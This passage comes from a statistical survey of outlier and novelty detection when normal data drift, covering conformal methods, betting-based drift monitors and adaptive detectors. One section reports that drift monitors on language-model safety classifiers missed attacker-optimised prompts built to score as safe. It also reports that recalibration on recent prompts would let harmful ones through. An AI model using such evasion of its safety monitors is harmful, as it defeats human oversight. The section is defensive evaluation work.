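The second term is largest for exactly the inputs that the detector should flag under the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Weighting therefore counts outliers as normal inputs that have become more common, which raises the threshold.

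In the Gaussian example without any drift, even perfect estimation of this quantity leads to the following results at α = 0.05.

| Outliers in the stream | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.645 | 5.0% | 64% |
| 1% | 1.70 | 4.4% | 62% |
| 10% | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 30% | 2.98 | 0.1% | 16% |

With a large calibration set, this correction makes the detector flag at most a share α of the whole stream. If a share π of the stream are outliers, the detection rate therefore cannot exceed α/π. At α = 5% and π = 30%, the detector can catch at most a sixth of the outliers, whatever score it uses. The correction still limits the false alarm rate to at most α/(1 − π), which is 5.6% when π = 10%.

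Removing suspected outliers before estimating the weights does not eliminate the circularity. The old detector also flags drifted normal inputs, and discarding these along with the outliers would remove much of the evidence of drift and make their weights too small. Unlabelled data are not always enough to tell which of the discarded inputs were normal.

### Comparing each input with similar ones

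Some inputs are unusual only in context. For example, 300 bicycle hires an hour may be normal at eight in the morning but strange at three. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how an input's score ranks among the scores of inputs with similar covariates, such as the time of day. They add the unlabelled test data to make this estimate more precise, using estimated weights to reduce the influence of outliers. They then rank the result among the corresponding results for the calibration examples, so a poor estimate reduces detection power but does not invalidate the p-value.

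On bicycle-hire data with artificial outliers and a 20% limit on the false discovery rate, the method detected 57% of outliers with a false discovery rate of 15.8%. Ordinary conformal p-values built on the same score detected 26%.

The final ranking treats calibration examples and new normal inputs as exchangeable, so the theorem requires their covariates to have the same distribution. More hiring at night would break this condition even if the pattern at each hour stayed the same. Wu and colleagues simulated such violations, again with a 20% limit, by changing one covariate's distribution from N(0,1). Moving its mean or increasing its variance did not raise the false discovery rate. Reducing the variance tended to push the rate above the limit, though it was still around 20% when the variance was halved.

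The simulation's design may partly explain this robustness. The normal data were noisiest when the covariate was near zero. Moving the covariate's mean or increasing its variance sends more inputs to less noisy regions, where false alarms are less likely, while reducing the variance does the opposite. A drift towards noisier regions could increase false alarms more than these tests suggest.

### Monitoring for drift

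An operator can also monitor the stream for drift and recalibrate the threshold when a test raises an alarm, instead of correcting it continuously. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run on a fresh batch every day, has a 99% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 90 days. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising one.

Such tests work like a series of bets against the hypothesis of no drift. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new input multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is 1 if there is no drift. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

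The difficulty lies in finding fair odds without knowing P. Standard versions rank each input among all earlier ones, including those from the stream. After a drift, the drifted inputs join this reference set and make later ones look ordinary. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the calibration set fixed and calculate the odds exactly. The n calibration scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. Without drift, the probability that input number t of the stream falls in a given gap is

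(1 + number of earlier stream inputs in that gap)/(n + t).

With a single calibration score, for example, the first input's score is equally likely to fall above or below it. If it falls above, the next input's score also falls above with probability 2/3, because the calibration score is probably low. These probabilities hold for any continuous distribution P, and for other distributions if ties are broken at random.

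Kuang and Xia tested the method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. With 20 clean calibration images, it reached an 80% chance of detection after 28 corrupted images, compared with 176 for a standard test with a growing reference set. With 50 calibration images, the method took 20 corrupted images and the standard test took 40.

The choice of bet affects which drifts the test can detect. A bet that scores will generally rise or fall almost never detected a change from N(0,1) to N(0,1.5²) within 1,000 inputs, because the two tails cancel out. A bet on distance from the middle nearly always detected the change. Averaging the wealth from both bets preserves the false-alarm guarantee and lets the test detect either kind of drift.

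### What a fixed calibration set cannot support

Kuang and Xia's guarantee averages over calibration sets. They prove that no useful test can limit the false-alarm probability to α for every individual calibration set and every P. Any finite calibration set could have come from a distribution that matches the drifted one, Q, except for a tiny probability concentrated on the observed calibration values. A stream from that distribution contains no drift, so the test may raise an alarm with probability at most α. Over any finite period, a stream from Q looks practically the same, so the test can detect Q with probability at most α.

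Even with the weaker, averaged guarantee, an unlimited stream does not ensure detection. The stream can reveal Q completely, but everything known about P comes from n examples. For a drift from N(0,1) to N(m,1), the probability of ever detecting it is at most

Φ(√n·|m| − 1.645)

at α = 0.05. With m = 0.5, this ceiling is 47% for 10 calibration examples and 97% for 50. With m = 0.1, it is 26% for 100 examples and 94% for 1,000. In Kuang and Xia's method, the odds also adjust to the stream. If drifted inputs keep landing in the same gaps, the test comes to treat those gaps as wide ones, so a drift present from the start may go undetected if it does not raise an alarm early.

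Operators who expect to reset their monitor after each alarm may instead prefer a guarantee on the average time until a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides one. With α = 0.001, this average should be at least 1,000 inputs. The monitor learns from the stream which kind of change to bet on. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 examples gave effective control in the paper's experiments.

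### Drift alarms on AI safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested both monitoring and reweighting on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference.

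In 694 of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a paired stream without a change. It also raised an alarm in each of the other 106 runs, but either before the change or on the paired stream as well. With the shorter window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. These rates apply only to streams of the tested length, because Leong set the alarm thresholds by simulation and the monitor has no anytime guarantee. When Leong mixed in harmless programming questions, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier, DeBERTa, rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The monitor also missed attacks that left the scores looking normal. In 38 of 40 runs, it failed to detect prompts that an attacker had optimised to make DeBERTa rate them as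 safe.

After an alarm, Leong reweighted the calibration set to restore the coverage of the classifiers' prediction sets, which should have contained the true label 90% of the time. For paraphrased prompts, reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, it added at most 1.5 percentage points.

The weights came from a logistic regression on each classifier's 768 to 4,096 internal features. With so many features and only a few hundred prompts, the regression could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt the minimum permitted weight, and because the weights were equal, they made no correction. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally look reassuring. Compressing the features to 32 numbers raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for the Llama Guard classifier and from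 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this on the other kinds of change.

All of Leong's calibration prompts were harmless and all the prompts after the change counted as harmful, so the alarms responded to the arrival of outliers as much as to new wording. Harmless users whose prompts received the same scores would have set off the same alarms. An outlier detector that automatically recalibrated on the latest prompts would have started accepting the harmful ones.

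## Can unlabelled data tell drift from outliers?

Outliers in an unlabelled stream distort any estimate of drift based on that stream. But if the normal data have not drifted, the stream is useful, because any real difference between it and the calibration data must come from outliers.

### Learning from a contaminated stream

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that an engineer can learn the best detector from normal examples and a contaminated stream, without a single labelled outlier. If a share π of the stream are outliers and the normal data have not drifted, the stream's density divided by p is

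(1 − π) + π × q(x)/p(x).

This expression made the drift weights in the previous section wrong, but it is useful here because it ranks inputs in the same order as q/p whenever π is above zero. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test of normal data against the stream is therefore also the best test of normal data against the outliers. Without knowing π, the engineer can train a classifier to separate normal data from the stream and set its threshold on held-back normal data.

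The table applies this to the earlier example with four kinds of input, for a stream with 10% outliers.

| Kind of input | Share of normal data | Share of stream | Stream ÷ normal | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.828 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.033 | 1.1 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.120 | 2.4 | 15 |

The method can even find outliers that look typical, such as the earlier ones that all score between 0 and 0.1. That interval holds 4% of normal data but 13.6% of the stream, so the classifier learns to flag it, though normal data alone would give no reason to.

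The drawback is that rare outliers have little effect on the share of the stream that a detector accepts. If two detectors have the same false-alarm rate but one misses ten percentage points more outliers, the shares they accept differ by only 0.1 points when π is 1%. Blanchard and colleagues' bound on the excess Type II error therefore grows like 1/π. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so matching the bound for 100 labelled outliers at π = 1% takes about a million stream inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. About 10,000 of those would be outliers.

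If the stream contains no outliers (π = 0), the classifier has to separate two identical distributions and can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing in a few artificial outliers, spread uniformly. The classifier then learns to flag low-density inputs when there are no real outliers, and the artificial ones have little effect when there are enough real ones. One artificial outlier per thousand inputs adds about one percentage point to the bound on the excess Type II error when π is 10%, and about ten points when π is 1%.

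### How many outliers are there?

Learning the detector does not require knowing π, but estimating its detection rate does. Even unlimited data may not determine π, because a stream with 10% outliers can have the same distribution as one with 20% outliers, half of which are distributed exactly like normal inputs.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore define the contamination rate as the smallest π that could explain the stream. This equals the true share if Q is irreducible, meaning that Q is not a mixture of P and some other distribution. When both have densities, irreducibility requires q/p to come arbitrarily close to zero. In the table, the ratio never falls below 0.2, so one fifth of the outliers could be normal data. The smallest share that explains the stream is then 1 − 0.92 = 8%, while the true share is 10%.

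In the Gaussian example, q/p is exp(2s − 2), which approaches zero as the score s falls. A stream with 10% outliers contains 90.1% as many scores below −1 as normal data alone would, so the estimated outlier share is 9.9%. Irreducibility holds in this example even though both densities are positive everywhere, so every input could belong to either group. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that irreducibility always fails under that condition, which is true when there are finitely many kinds of input. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that if the supposedly clean sample also contains outliers, identifying the shares requires irreducibility in both directions.

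A finite sample can still give a lower bound on π. At most all the outliers fall in any region A, so the stream's share in A is at most (1 − π)P(A) + π. Rearranging gives

π ≥ [stream share in A − P(A)]/[1 − P(A)].

In the Gaussian stream, 10.9% of scores exceed 1.645, compared with 5% of normal scores, so at least 6.2% of inputs are outliers. Blanchard and colleagues turn this calculation into a lower confidence bound that holds for every P and Q. They also prove that no useful upper bound holds this generally when inputs vary continuously, because outliers can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal inputs. The stream therefore cannot be used to rule out outliers.

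### Several normal classes with changing shares

*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) allows a limited kind of drift. The normal data consist of several labelled classes, such as clear and smoky surgical frames. The shares of these classes may change and a new outlier class may appear, but the distribution within each normal class must stay the same.

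Their method, BCOPS, trains one classifier per class to separate that class from the unlabelled stream. It then calculates a new input's conformal p-value for each class and rejects the classes whose p-value is below α. If it rejects every class, it labels the input an outlier. It rejects an input's true class with probability at most α, so the false-alarm rate is also at most α for any mix of classes, even with poor classifiers and without drift weights. The method uses half of the data to train the classifiers and the other half for ranking, then swaps the halves.

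BCOPS can also estimate its own detection rate. Suppose it flags 1,200 of 10,000 inputs, 90% of all inputs are normal, and it flags 4% of the normal ones. Then about 360 of the flagged inputs are normal and the other 840 are outliers. There are 1,000 outliers in total, so the detection rate is 84%.

Guan and Tibshirani estimate the share of normal inputs from regions that they assume contain no outliers. With one normal class, the estimate is the fraction of the stream that falls in the region divided by the fraction of normal data that falls there. With K classes, K regions give K equations for the unknown class shares, and these equations must have a unique solution. If some outliers do fall in these regions, the estimated normal share is too high, and so is the estimated detection rate. In the example, estimating the normal share at 91% instead of 90% raises the estimated detection rate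 from 84% to 93%.

In a simulation with two normal classes and α = 0.05, BCOPS caught 84% of outliers, compared with 46% for a detector that flags low-density inputs. Guan and Tibshirani also tested it on network connections, with some types of attack missing from the training data. They chose α = 0.05% because the estimated detection rate reached 95% at that level. BCOPS flagged 0.06% of ordinary connections and, by the counts in the paper's results table, 98% of the new attacks (the text gives 97.3%). An ordinary random-forest classifier labelled more than half of those attacks as normal traffic.

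### Two explanations for the same stream

Guan and Tibshirani note that when the distribution within a class can also change, the problem is not identifiable without further constraints. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculates how much this can reduce detection.

Let τ be the threshold that a share α of the original normal scores exceed, and let T be the distribution of the normal scores above it. Consider two situations:

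- **Drift.** The normal data have changed from P to (1 − π)P + πT, and there are no outliers.
- **Outliers.** The normal data still follow P, and a share π of the stream are outliers with distribution T.

In both situations, the calibration data come from P and the stream has the distribution (1 − π)P + πT. A method that uses only these data cannot distinguish the two situations, so it applies the same flagging rule in both.

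Suppose that it flags a region A, and let u = T(A). The scores above τ make up a share α of P, so P(A) is at least αu. In the drift situation, the false-alarm rate is

(1 − π)P(A) + πT(A) ≥ u[α(1 − π) + π].

If this rate is at most α, then

u ≤ κ = α/(π + α(1 − π)).

In the outlier situation, u is the detection rate, so any method that keeps its false-alarm limit under drift catches at most a fraction κ of these outliers. If the method's region depends on the sample and the method keeps the limit with 95% probability under drift, its detection rate is at most κ with at least 95% probability when outliers arrive. Someone who knew that the normal data had not changed could keep the threshold at τ and catch every outlier.

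| Share of outliers π | κ at α = 0.10 | κ at α = 0.05 | κ at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.503 |
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 0.513 | 0.168 |
| 0.10 | 0.526 | 0.345 | 0.092 |

For example, let P be N(0,1), with α = 0.10 and π = 0.05. The old threshold, 1.28, would flag 14.5% of the drifted normal data. Raising it to 1.48 restores the 10% limit, but if the stream contains outliers instead, the new threshold catches only 69% of them.

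This ceiling is for a worst case built like Huber's least favourable pairs, and it does not predict how many ordinary outliers can be caught. If the 5% of outliers follow N(2,1), flagging the top 10% of the stream stays within the limit under either explanation. It catches 70% of the outliers, compared with 76% at the old threshold, so it keeps 91% of the detections. If every outlier scores above every normal input, flagging the top 10% catches them all.

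### Correcting the threshold without labels

Balachandran proposes a correction called CDC, which sets the threshold on recent stream inputs without trying to decide which of them are normal.

1. Calculate each stream input's conformal p-value against the old calibration set. Without drift, half of the normal inputs have p-values above ½, while clear outliers have none. If a share v of the stream has p-values above ½, the estimate of π is 1 − 2v. Adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper estimate, π⁺.
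2. Choose the threshold that a share α(1 − π⁺) of the recent stream exceeds, less another margin for sampling error.

With high probability, at most a share α(1 − π⁺) of future stream inputs will then exceed the threshold, if they come from the same distribution as the recent ones. Even if every input above the threshold is normal, the false-alarm rate is at most α(1 − π⁺)/(1 − π). This is no more than α if π⁺ is at least π.

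Upward drift makes the estimate of π too high, because fewer normal inputs have p-values above ½. Outliers that look more ordinary than the median normal input make it too low. Balachandran's condition is that the effect of drift is at least as large as the effect of these outliers:

(1 − π)(½ − share of normal inputs with p > ½) ≥ π × share of outliers with p > ½.

Unlabelled data cannot confirm this. An operator can instead replace π⁺ with a fixed cap, such as 10%, and the guarantee then holds whenever the true share of outliers is below the cap, whatever they look like. Breaking the condition does limited harm when outliers are rare. Even with π⁺ = 0, the false-alarm rate is at most α/(1 − π), or 11.1% for α = π = 0.10.

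The condition holds for the outliers in the two-situation argument, although Balachandran states that it fails. Those outliers all have p-values of about α or less, so none exceed ½. They limit how much CDC can detect but don't affect whether it controls false alarms.

The next table shows CDC in the Gaussian example with α = 0.10, after normal scores have drifted to N(0.5,1). Outliers make up 5% of the stream, and the samples are large enough to ignore the margins.

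| Method | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 1.28 | 21.7% | 76% |
| CDC with estimated π | 2.24 | 4.1% | 40% |
| CDC with π capped at 10% | 1.99 | 6.8% | 50% |
| Threshold set on labelled data | 1.78 | 10.0% | 59% |

CDC estimates that 41% of the stream are outliers because it counts most of the drift as contamination. The fixed cap does better here and needs no assumption about how the outliers score, but it would lose its guarantee if more than 10% of the stream were outliers.

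Balachandran's experiments show a similar pattern across 96 settings, each combining a network's features with a normal and an outlier dataset of images, text or documents. The score measures distance to the nearest normal examples. With a nominal limit of 0.10, a fixed threshold gave an average false-alarm rate of 0.194. CDC reduced the rate to 0.042 in the 1,695 runs where drift had raised false alarms substantially and outliers made up at most 10% of the stream. The highest rate in any of these runs was 0.075. In about half of the runs, outliers arrived in bursts, which breaks the theorem's assumption of independent inputs, but the average rate in those runs was still 0.041.

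In the median run, CDC detected 67% as many outliers as an oracle whose threshold was set with labelled test data. The figure was 78% for general-purpose image networks and 59% for text. Dropping the sampling margin on π raised the overall median only to 71%, so most of the loss has another cause. The Gaussian example suggests that the main cause is CDC mistaking drift for outliers.

| Share of outliers | Median share of oracle detections kept | Worst-case ceiling κ |
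|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 54% | 53% |

Two of the medians exceed the ceiling, which is possible because the benchmark outliers were not the worst-case ones. As Balachandran acknowledges, a median close to the ceiling is therefore not evidence that CDC is nearly optimal on these data.

The drift in these experiments was the difference between training and test examples, not a change over time. Balachandran used the training examples both to rescale the features and to set the fixed threshold. Part of the difference may therefore be overfitting, and a fresh calibration set would remove that part without any correction.

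### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some adaptive detectors update their stored examples as well as their threshold. One design keeps a bank of inputs that looked like outliers and gives a higher score to anything similar. It adds the most suspicious inputs from each batch to the bank, always taking the same share of the batch. If a batch contains no outliers, the detector adds normal inputs, which makes similar normal inputs look more suspicious. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning.

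Let z be the share of the bank that is actually normal. Suppose that a batch adds a inputs, bringing the bank to n, and that a share f(z) of the additions are normal on average. The expected new value is

z + (a/n)[f(z) − z].

For example, suppose a bank contains 100 inputs, 20 of them normal. Adding ten more, six of them normal, raises z from 0.20 to 0.20 + (10/110)(0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.236.

The measured values of f closely followed the line c + gz, where c is the share of wrong additions to a clean bank and g is the strength of the feedback. If g is below 1, z settles at the smaller of c/(1 − g) and 1. If g is 1 or more, any positive c eventually fills the bank with normal inputs. The table gives the values measured at each contamination rate and the long-run share they imply.

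| Share of outliers in stream | Wrong additions to a clean bank, c | Feedback, g | Long-run normal share of bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Feedback matters most at intermediate rates. At π = 0.10, it raises the normal share of the bank from 17% to 74%. At π = 0.01, the bank would be 94% normal even without feedback, because the detector must add something from every batch.

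In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, the updates reduced AUROC by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without them. The loss was 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. In a subset of 12 settings, the loss grew from 0.08 when the detector added 5% of each batch to 0.37 when it added 50%.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, tests each candidate for its bank against a frozen reserve of normal examples, using a fixed score. It adds an input only on strong evidence (a p-value of about 0.006 or less with the paper's settings) and may add nothing from a batch. With 95% confidence over the draw of the reserve, WARDEN adds on average at most 0.62 normal inputs per batch of 64, whatever is already in the bank. In the main experiments, normal inputs never made up more than 11.1% of WARDEN's bank, compared with usually more than 90% of the unprotected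 bank.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the outliers, but it does not protect the detection rate. When Balachandran moved each outlier halfway towards its nearest normal example, WARDEN's detection rate fell from 62% to 4%, while its false-alarm rate stayed within the limit.

The reserve must also match current normal data, and in these experiments it came from labelled test examples. If normal scores drifted from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) while the reserve stayed the same, the chance that a normal input passed the p-value test would rise from 0.6% to 2.2%. For the features tested, using no outlier bank worked better. WARDEN divides its false-alarm limit between the original score and similarity to the bank, and in the median run it caught 11 percentage points fewer outliers than the original score did with the whole limit.

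### Adaptation without an error guarantee

*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from RTTAD, an adaptive method for tabular data. RTTAD trains a network to reconstruct normal rows from partly masked ones and uses the reconstruction error as the score. On unlabelled test data, it selects the rows that look most clearly normal and most clearly anomalous. It then trains the network to reconstruct the first group better and the second worse, and repeats the process.

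The experiments created drift by dividing each dataset's normal rows into clusters and training only on part of the largest one. Adaptation raised AUROC on 13 of the 15 datasets, and the average across all 15 rose from 0.783 to 0.841. Without the step that pulls normal-looking rows towards known normal examples and pushes other rows away, average AUROC fell to 0.643, compared with 0.783 for no adaptation.

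Huang and colleagues do not bound either error. Their final threshold flags a share of the test data equal to the contamination rate π, so the user must know π. The number of false alarms then depends on how well the score ranks the rows.

They argue that labelling mistakes do not keep growing during adaptation, because the accuracy of the selected labels fluctuated over the first four rounds on the four datasets they examined. On Pendigits, one of the four, only 7% of the supposed anomalies were real in the first round and none were in the next three. AUROC still rose from 0.414 to 0.731, so adaptation can help even when its anomaly labels are wrong. But Pendigits is a weak test of whether mistakes accumulate, because accuracy that starts at 7% has little room to fall.

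In these experiments, a cluster missing from the training data counts as normal only because the datasets label it normal. If that cluster were outliers instead, RTTAD would make exactly the same updates given the same rows.

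## When can a new category be found while the normal data drift?

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

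COVID-19 patients had arrived at the same time as hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left their other patients sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The other 410 daily alerts could have come from COVID-19 or from more severe cases of familiar illnesses. Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct.

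Wald and Saria (2023) use this example in *Birds of an Odd Feather* to motivate a method for finding a new category while the normal data drift. The learner has old normal data from P and an unlabelled new sample from (1 − π)P′ + πQ, where Q is the distribution of the new category. Here π is still the contamination rate and α is still the false-alarm limit, which now caps the share of old data that a detector may flag. Wald and Saria write these as α and β, respectively.

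### Why the learner needs an assumption

Suppose the new sample contains two kinds of patient in equal numbers, and neither kind appears in the old data. Either kind could be the drifted normal patients, with the other as the new category. A perfect classifier exists in each case, but the learner receives the same data in both. A classifier with error e in one case has error 1 − e in the other, so the learner's expected error is at least 0.5 in at least one case.

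This is Wald and Saria's impossibility result. The learner fails because nothing connects the old normal data to the new, not because of overlap. Overlap is the problem when outliers are not irreducible or when they imitate the upper tail of the normal data.

### Rare events must stay rare

Wald and Saria's assumption makes that connection. Take every region A that some detector in the class H flags and that contains at most a share α of the old data. Their divergence is

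d(α) = the largest value of 2|P′(A) − P(A)| over these regions.

The "Scarcity-of-Unicorns" assumption is that d(α) is at most some ε. Under this assumption, any detector that flags at most a share α of old data flags at most α + ε/2 of drifted normal inputs.

Total variation distance includes common events as well as rare ones, so it can be much larger than half the divergence. For the earlier Gaussian drift to N(0.5,1), total variation distance is 0.197, while half the divergence for detectors that flag high scores is 0.076 at α = 0.05 and 0.024 at α = 0.01. If the density ratio p′/p never exceeds some B ≥ 2, the divergence is at most 2(B − 1)α.

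### The constrained learning rule

The rule chooses the detector that flags the most of the new sample, among those that flag at most a share α of the old data. A made-up hospital example shows why this can work better than training a classifier to tell old data from new. The hospital's familiar patients are either planned or urgent. The urgent share of these patients rises from 20% in the old data to 70% in the new sample, while the mix of patients within each group stays the same. Patients with a new disease make up 10% of the new sample. Each available detector puts a threshold on either a severity score or a lung measurement, and the last three columns show what share of each group it flags.

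| Group | Old data | New sample | Severity, low threshold | Severity, high threshold | Lung measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 80% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Urgent | 20% | 63% | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| New disease | 0% | 10% | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| All old data | | | 20% | 1% | 0.4% |
| All of new sample | | | 68% | 3.7% | 10.3% |

A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart would use the low severity threshold. Its average error is 26%, compared with 45% for the lung measurement, because the samples differ more in their share of urgent patients than in the presence of the new disease. But when used to detect the disease, it flags 70% of familiar patients and misses half of the new ones. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of old data reduces detection of the new disease to 5%.

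With α = 1%, the constrained rule cannot select the low threshold. It selects the lung measurement, which flags more of the new sample than the high severity threshold does. This detector detects 90% of the new disease, and its false-alarm rate after drift is 1.4%.

The ordinary classifier would also succeed with unlimited data and no restriction on its form, because the density ratio between the samples is infinite for a disease that has never occurred before. The constrained rule helps when the class of detectors is limited or the sample is small.

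### The error bound

Let M(A) be the share of the new sample that a detector flags. It equals (1 − π)P′(A) + πQ(A), so the detector's total error, (1 − π) × Type I + π × Type II, can be rewritten as

total error = π − M(A) + 2(1 − π)P′(A).

For the lung measurement, this is 0.1 − 0.1026 + 1.8 × 0.014, or 2.3%. The learner cannot observe P′(A), but it is at most P(A) + d/2, where d is the divergence at the level P(A). Therefore

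total error ≤ π − M(A) + (1 − π)[2P(A) + d].

The contamination rate π is the same for every detector, so the learner can reduce the bound by flagging little of the old data and much of the new sample. (The theorem as printed omits the 2 before P(A), and would then be false even without drift. The proof in Wald and Saria's supplement includes it.)

For finite samples, let h* be the detector in H with the lowest total error, and let α* be the share of old data that it flags. The learner has n₀ old and n₁ new inputs. K₀ and K₁ are the Rademacher complexities of H for the two samples, which measure how well its detectors can fit random labels. The theorem requires

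α ≥ α* + K₀/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₀)).

With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the learned detector's total error then exceeds that of h* by at most

4ε + 2(α − α*) + K₀ + K₁ + √(2 ln(1/δ)) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁).

The term 4ε comes from drift, and more data cannot reduce it. (The proof would work with 2ε, because the divergence already includes a factor of 2.) The next term comes from setting the limit higher than h* requires. The remaining terms are sampling error.

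The proof first uses the lower bound on α to show that h* is very likely to be among the detectors the rule may choose. If so, the chosen detector flags at least as much of the new sample as h* does. By the formula for total error, the chosen detector can then be worse than h* only through sampling error or by flagging more drifted normal inputs. The limit α controls how many old inputs it flags, and the rare-event assumption then limits how many drifted ones it flags. This assumption must hold slightly above α, because a detector that meets the limit on the old sample may exceed it on the whole population.

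When the new category is rare, the bound is useful only with large samples. A detector that flags nothing has a total error of only π. With 10,000 inputs in each sample and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 5.9 percentage points, so at π = 5% the theorem cannot show that the learned detector is better than one that flags nothing. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the term falls to 1.9 points.

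It also gives little information about missed detections, since an excess total error of 2 points could mean 40 points of Type II error when π is 5%. The hospital example allows a more direct calculation. No kind of familiar patient has become more than 3.5 times as common, so a detector that flags at most 1% of old data has a false-alarm rate of at most 3.5% after drift. With unlimited data, the detector the rule chooses flags at least 10.3% of the new sample. False alarms account for at most 3.2 points of that, so at least 7.1 points come from the new disease. The Type II error is therefore at most 29%, regardless of which other detectors the class contains.

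### CoNoC and its experiments

Applying the rule directly worked poorly in practice. It trains a model to assign as much of the new sample as possible to the new category, although most of that sample is normal, and the model overfits. Wald and Saria's algorithm, CoNoC, instead minimises the share of old data flagged as new while requiring the model to flag at least a set share of the new sample. It trains models for several required shares. Among those that flag no more than 1% of held-out old data, it keeps the one that flags the most of the held-out new sample.

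The experiments used gene measurements from single cells (Tabula Muris) and intensive-care records (MIMIC-III). Each run treated one cell type or diagnosis as new. To create drift, Wald and Saria placed a random 10% to 100% of each remaining category in the old data and the rest in the new sample. They compared CoNoC with a classifier trained to tell old from new, and with a version that reweights the old data using estimated density ratios. The table averages results over 8 runs for the cells and 15 for the patients. Average precision is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over detection rates.

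| Method | Cells, AUROC | Cells, average precision | Patients, AUROC | Patients, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-versus-new classifier | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Reweighted classifier | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| CoNoC | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

CoNoC had the highest AUROC in 6 of the 8 runs on cells and 12 of the 15 on patients. Without drift, it did no better than the other methods. All the methods did poorly when the new category made up less than 0.2% of the new sample, and Wald and Saria left such cases out.

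The one result that depends on the threshold CoNoC chooses is less encouraging. When the flagged share of the new sample is used to estimate π, the estimate is off by an average of 44% of the true value on the patient data and 76% on the cell data.

### Choosing the limit

The limit α must be high enough to allow a good detector and low enough to exclude ones that mostly flag drift. In the hospital example, suppose the new disease makes up 2% of the new sample instead of 10%. At α = 1%, the high severity threshold flags 3.5% of the new sample and the lung measurement flags 3.2%, so the rule chooses severity and misses 95% of the disease. Lowering α to 0.5% fixes this, because a severity threshold that meets the new limit flags only about 1.8%. But below 0.4%, the limit excludes the lung measurement too.

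A user would not know where this narrow range lies. With 1,000 old patients, 0.5% is only five people, so sampling error could easily hide the difference. Wald and Saria suggest basing the limit on how much the new category is likely to resemble old data. They used 1% throughout, although a lower limit would have improved the results on cells, where true labels allow near-perfect detection. A lower limit did not help on patients, where even a classifier trained on true labels made substantial errors.

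CoNoC does not need the value of π, but it does need a suitable range of required shares to try. A later version searched from 2% to 45%. Its designers recommend setting the range with a simulation that hides a known category and checks how common it must be for the method to find it.

### A drift that breaks the assumption

Suppose transplant patients made up 0.5% of the hospital's old data. A nearby transplant unit then closes, and they become 20% of the hospital's familiar patients. Flagging them all uses half of the 1% limit and captures 18% of the new sample, more than flagging every case of the new disease could. The rule is therefore likely to flag them, and if it does, the false-alarm rate will be at least 20%. The divergence is at least 2 × (0.20 − 0.005), or 0.39.

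The user cannot detect this failure from the unlabelled sample, because a new disease that resembled transplant cases could produce the same data. Wald and Saria suggest checking against records from another hospital where no new category is likely. The user would look for a detector that flags at most a share α of the first hospital's old records and as many of the second's as possible. If the best detector flags 1% of the first hospital's records and 4% of the second's, the estimated divergence is 2 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.06. This estimate bounds the drift only if the first hospital has changed no more than the two hospitals differ, which the user must also assume.

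### Other assumptions that could replace it

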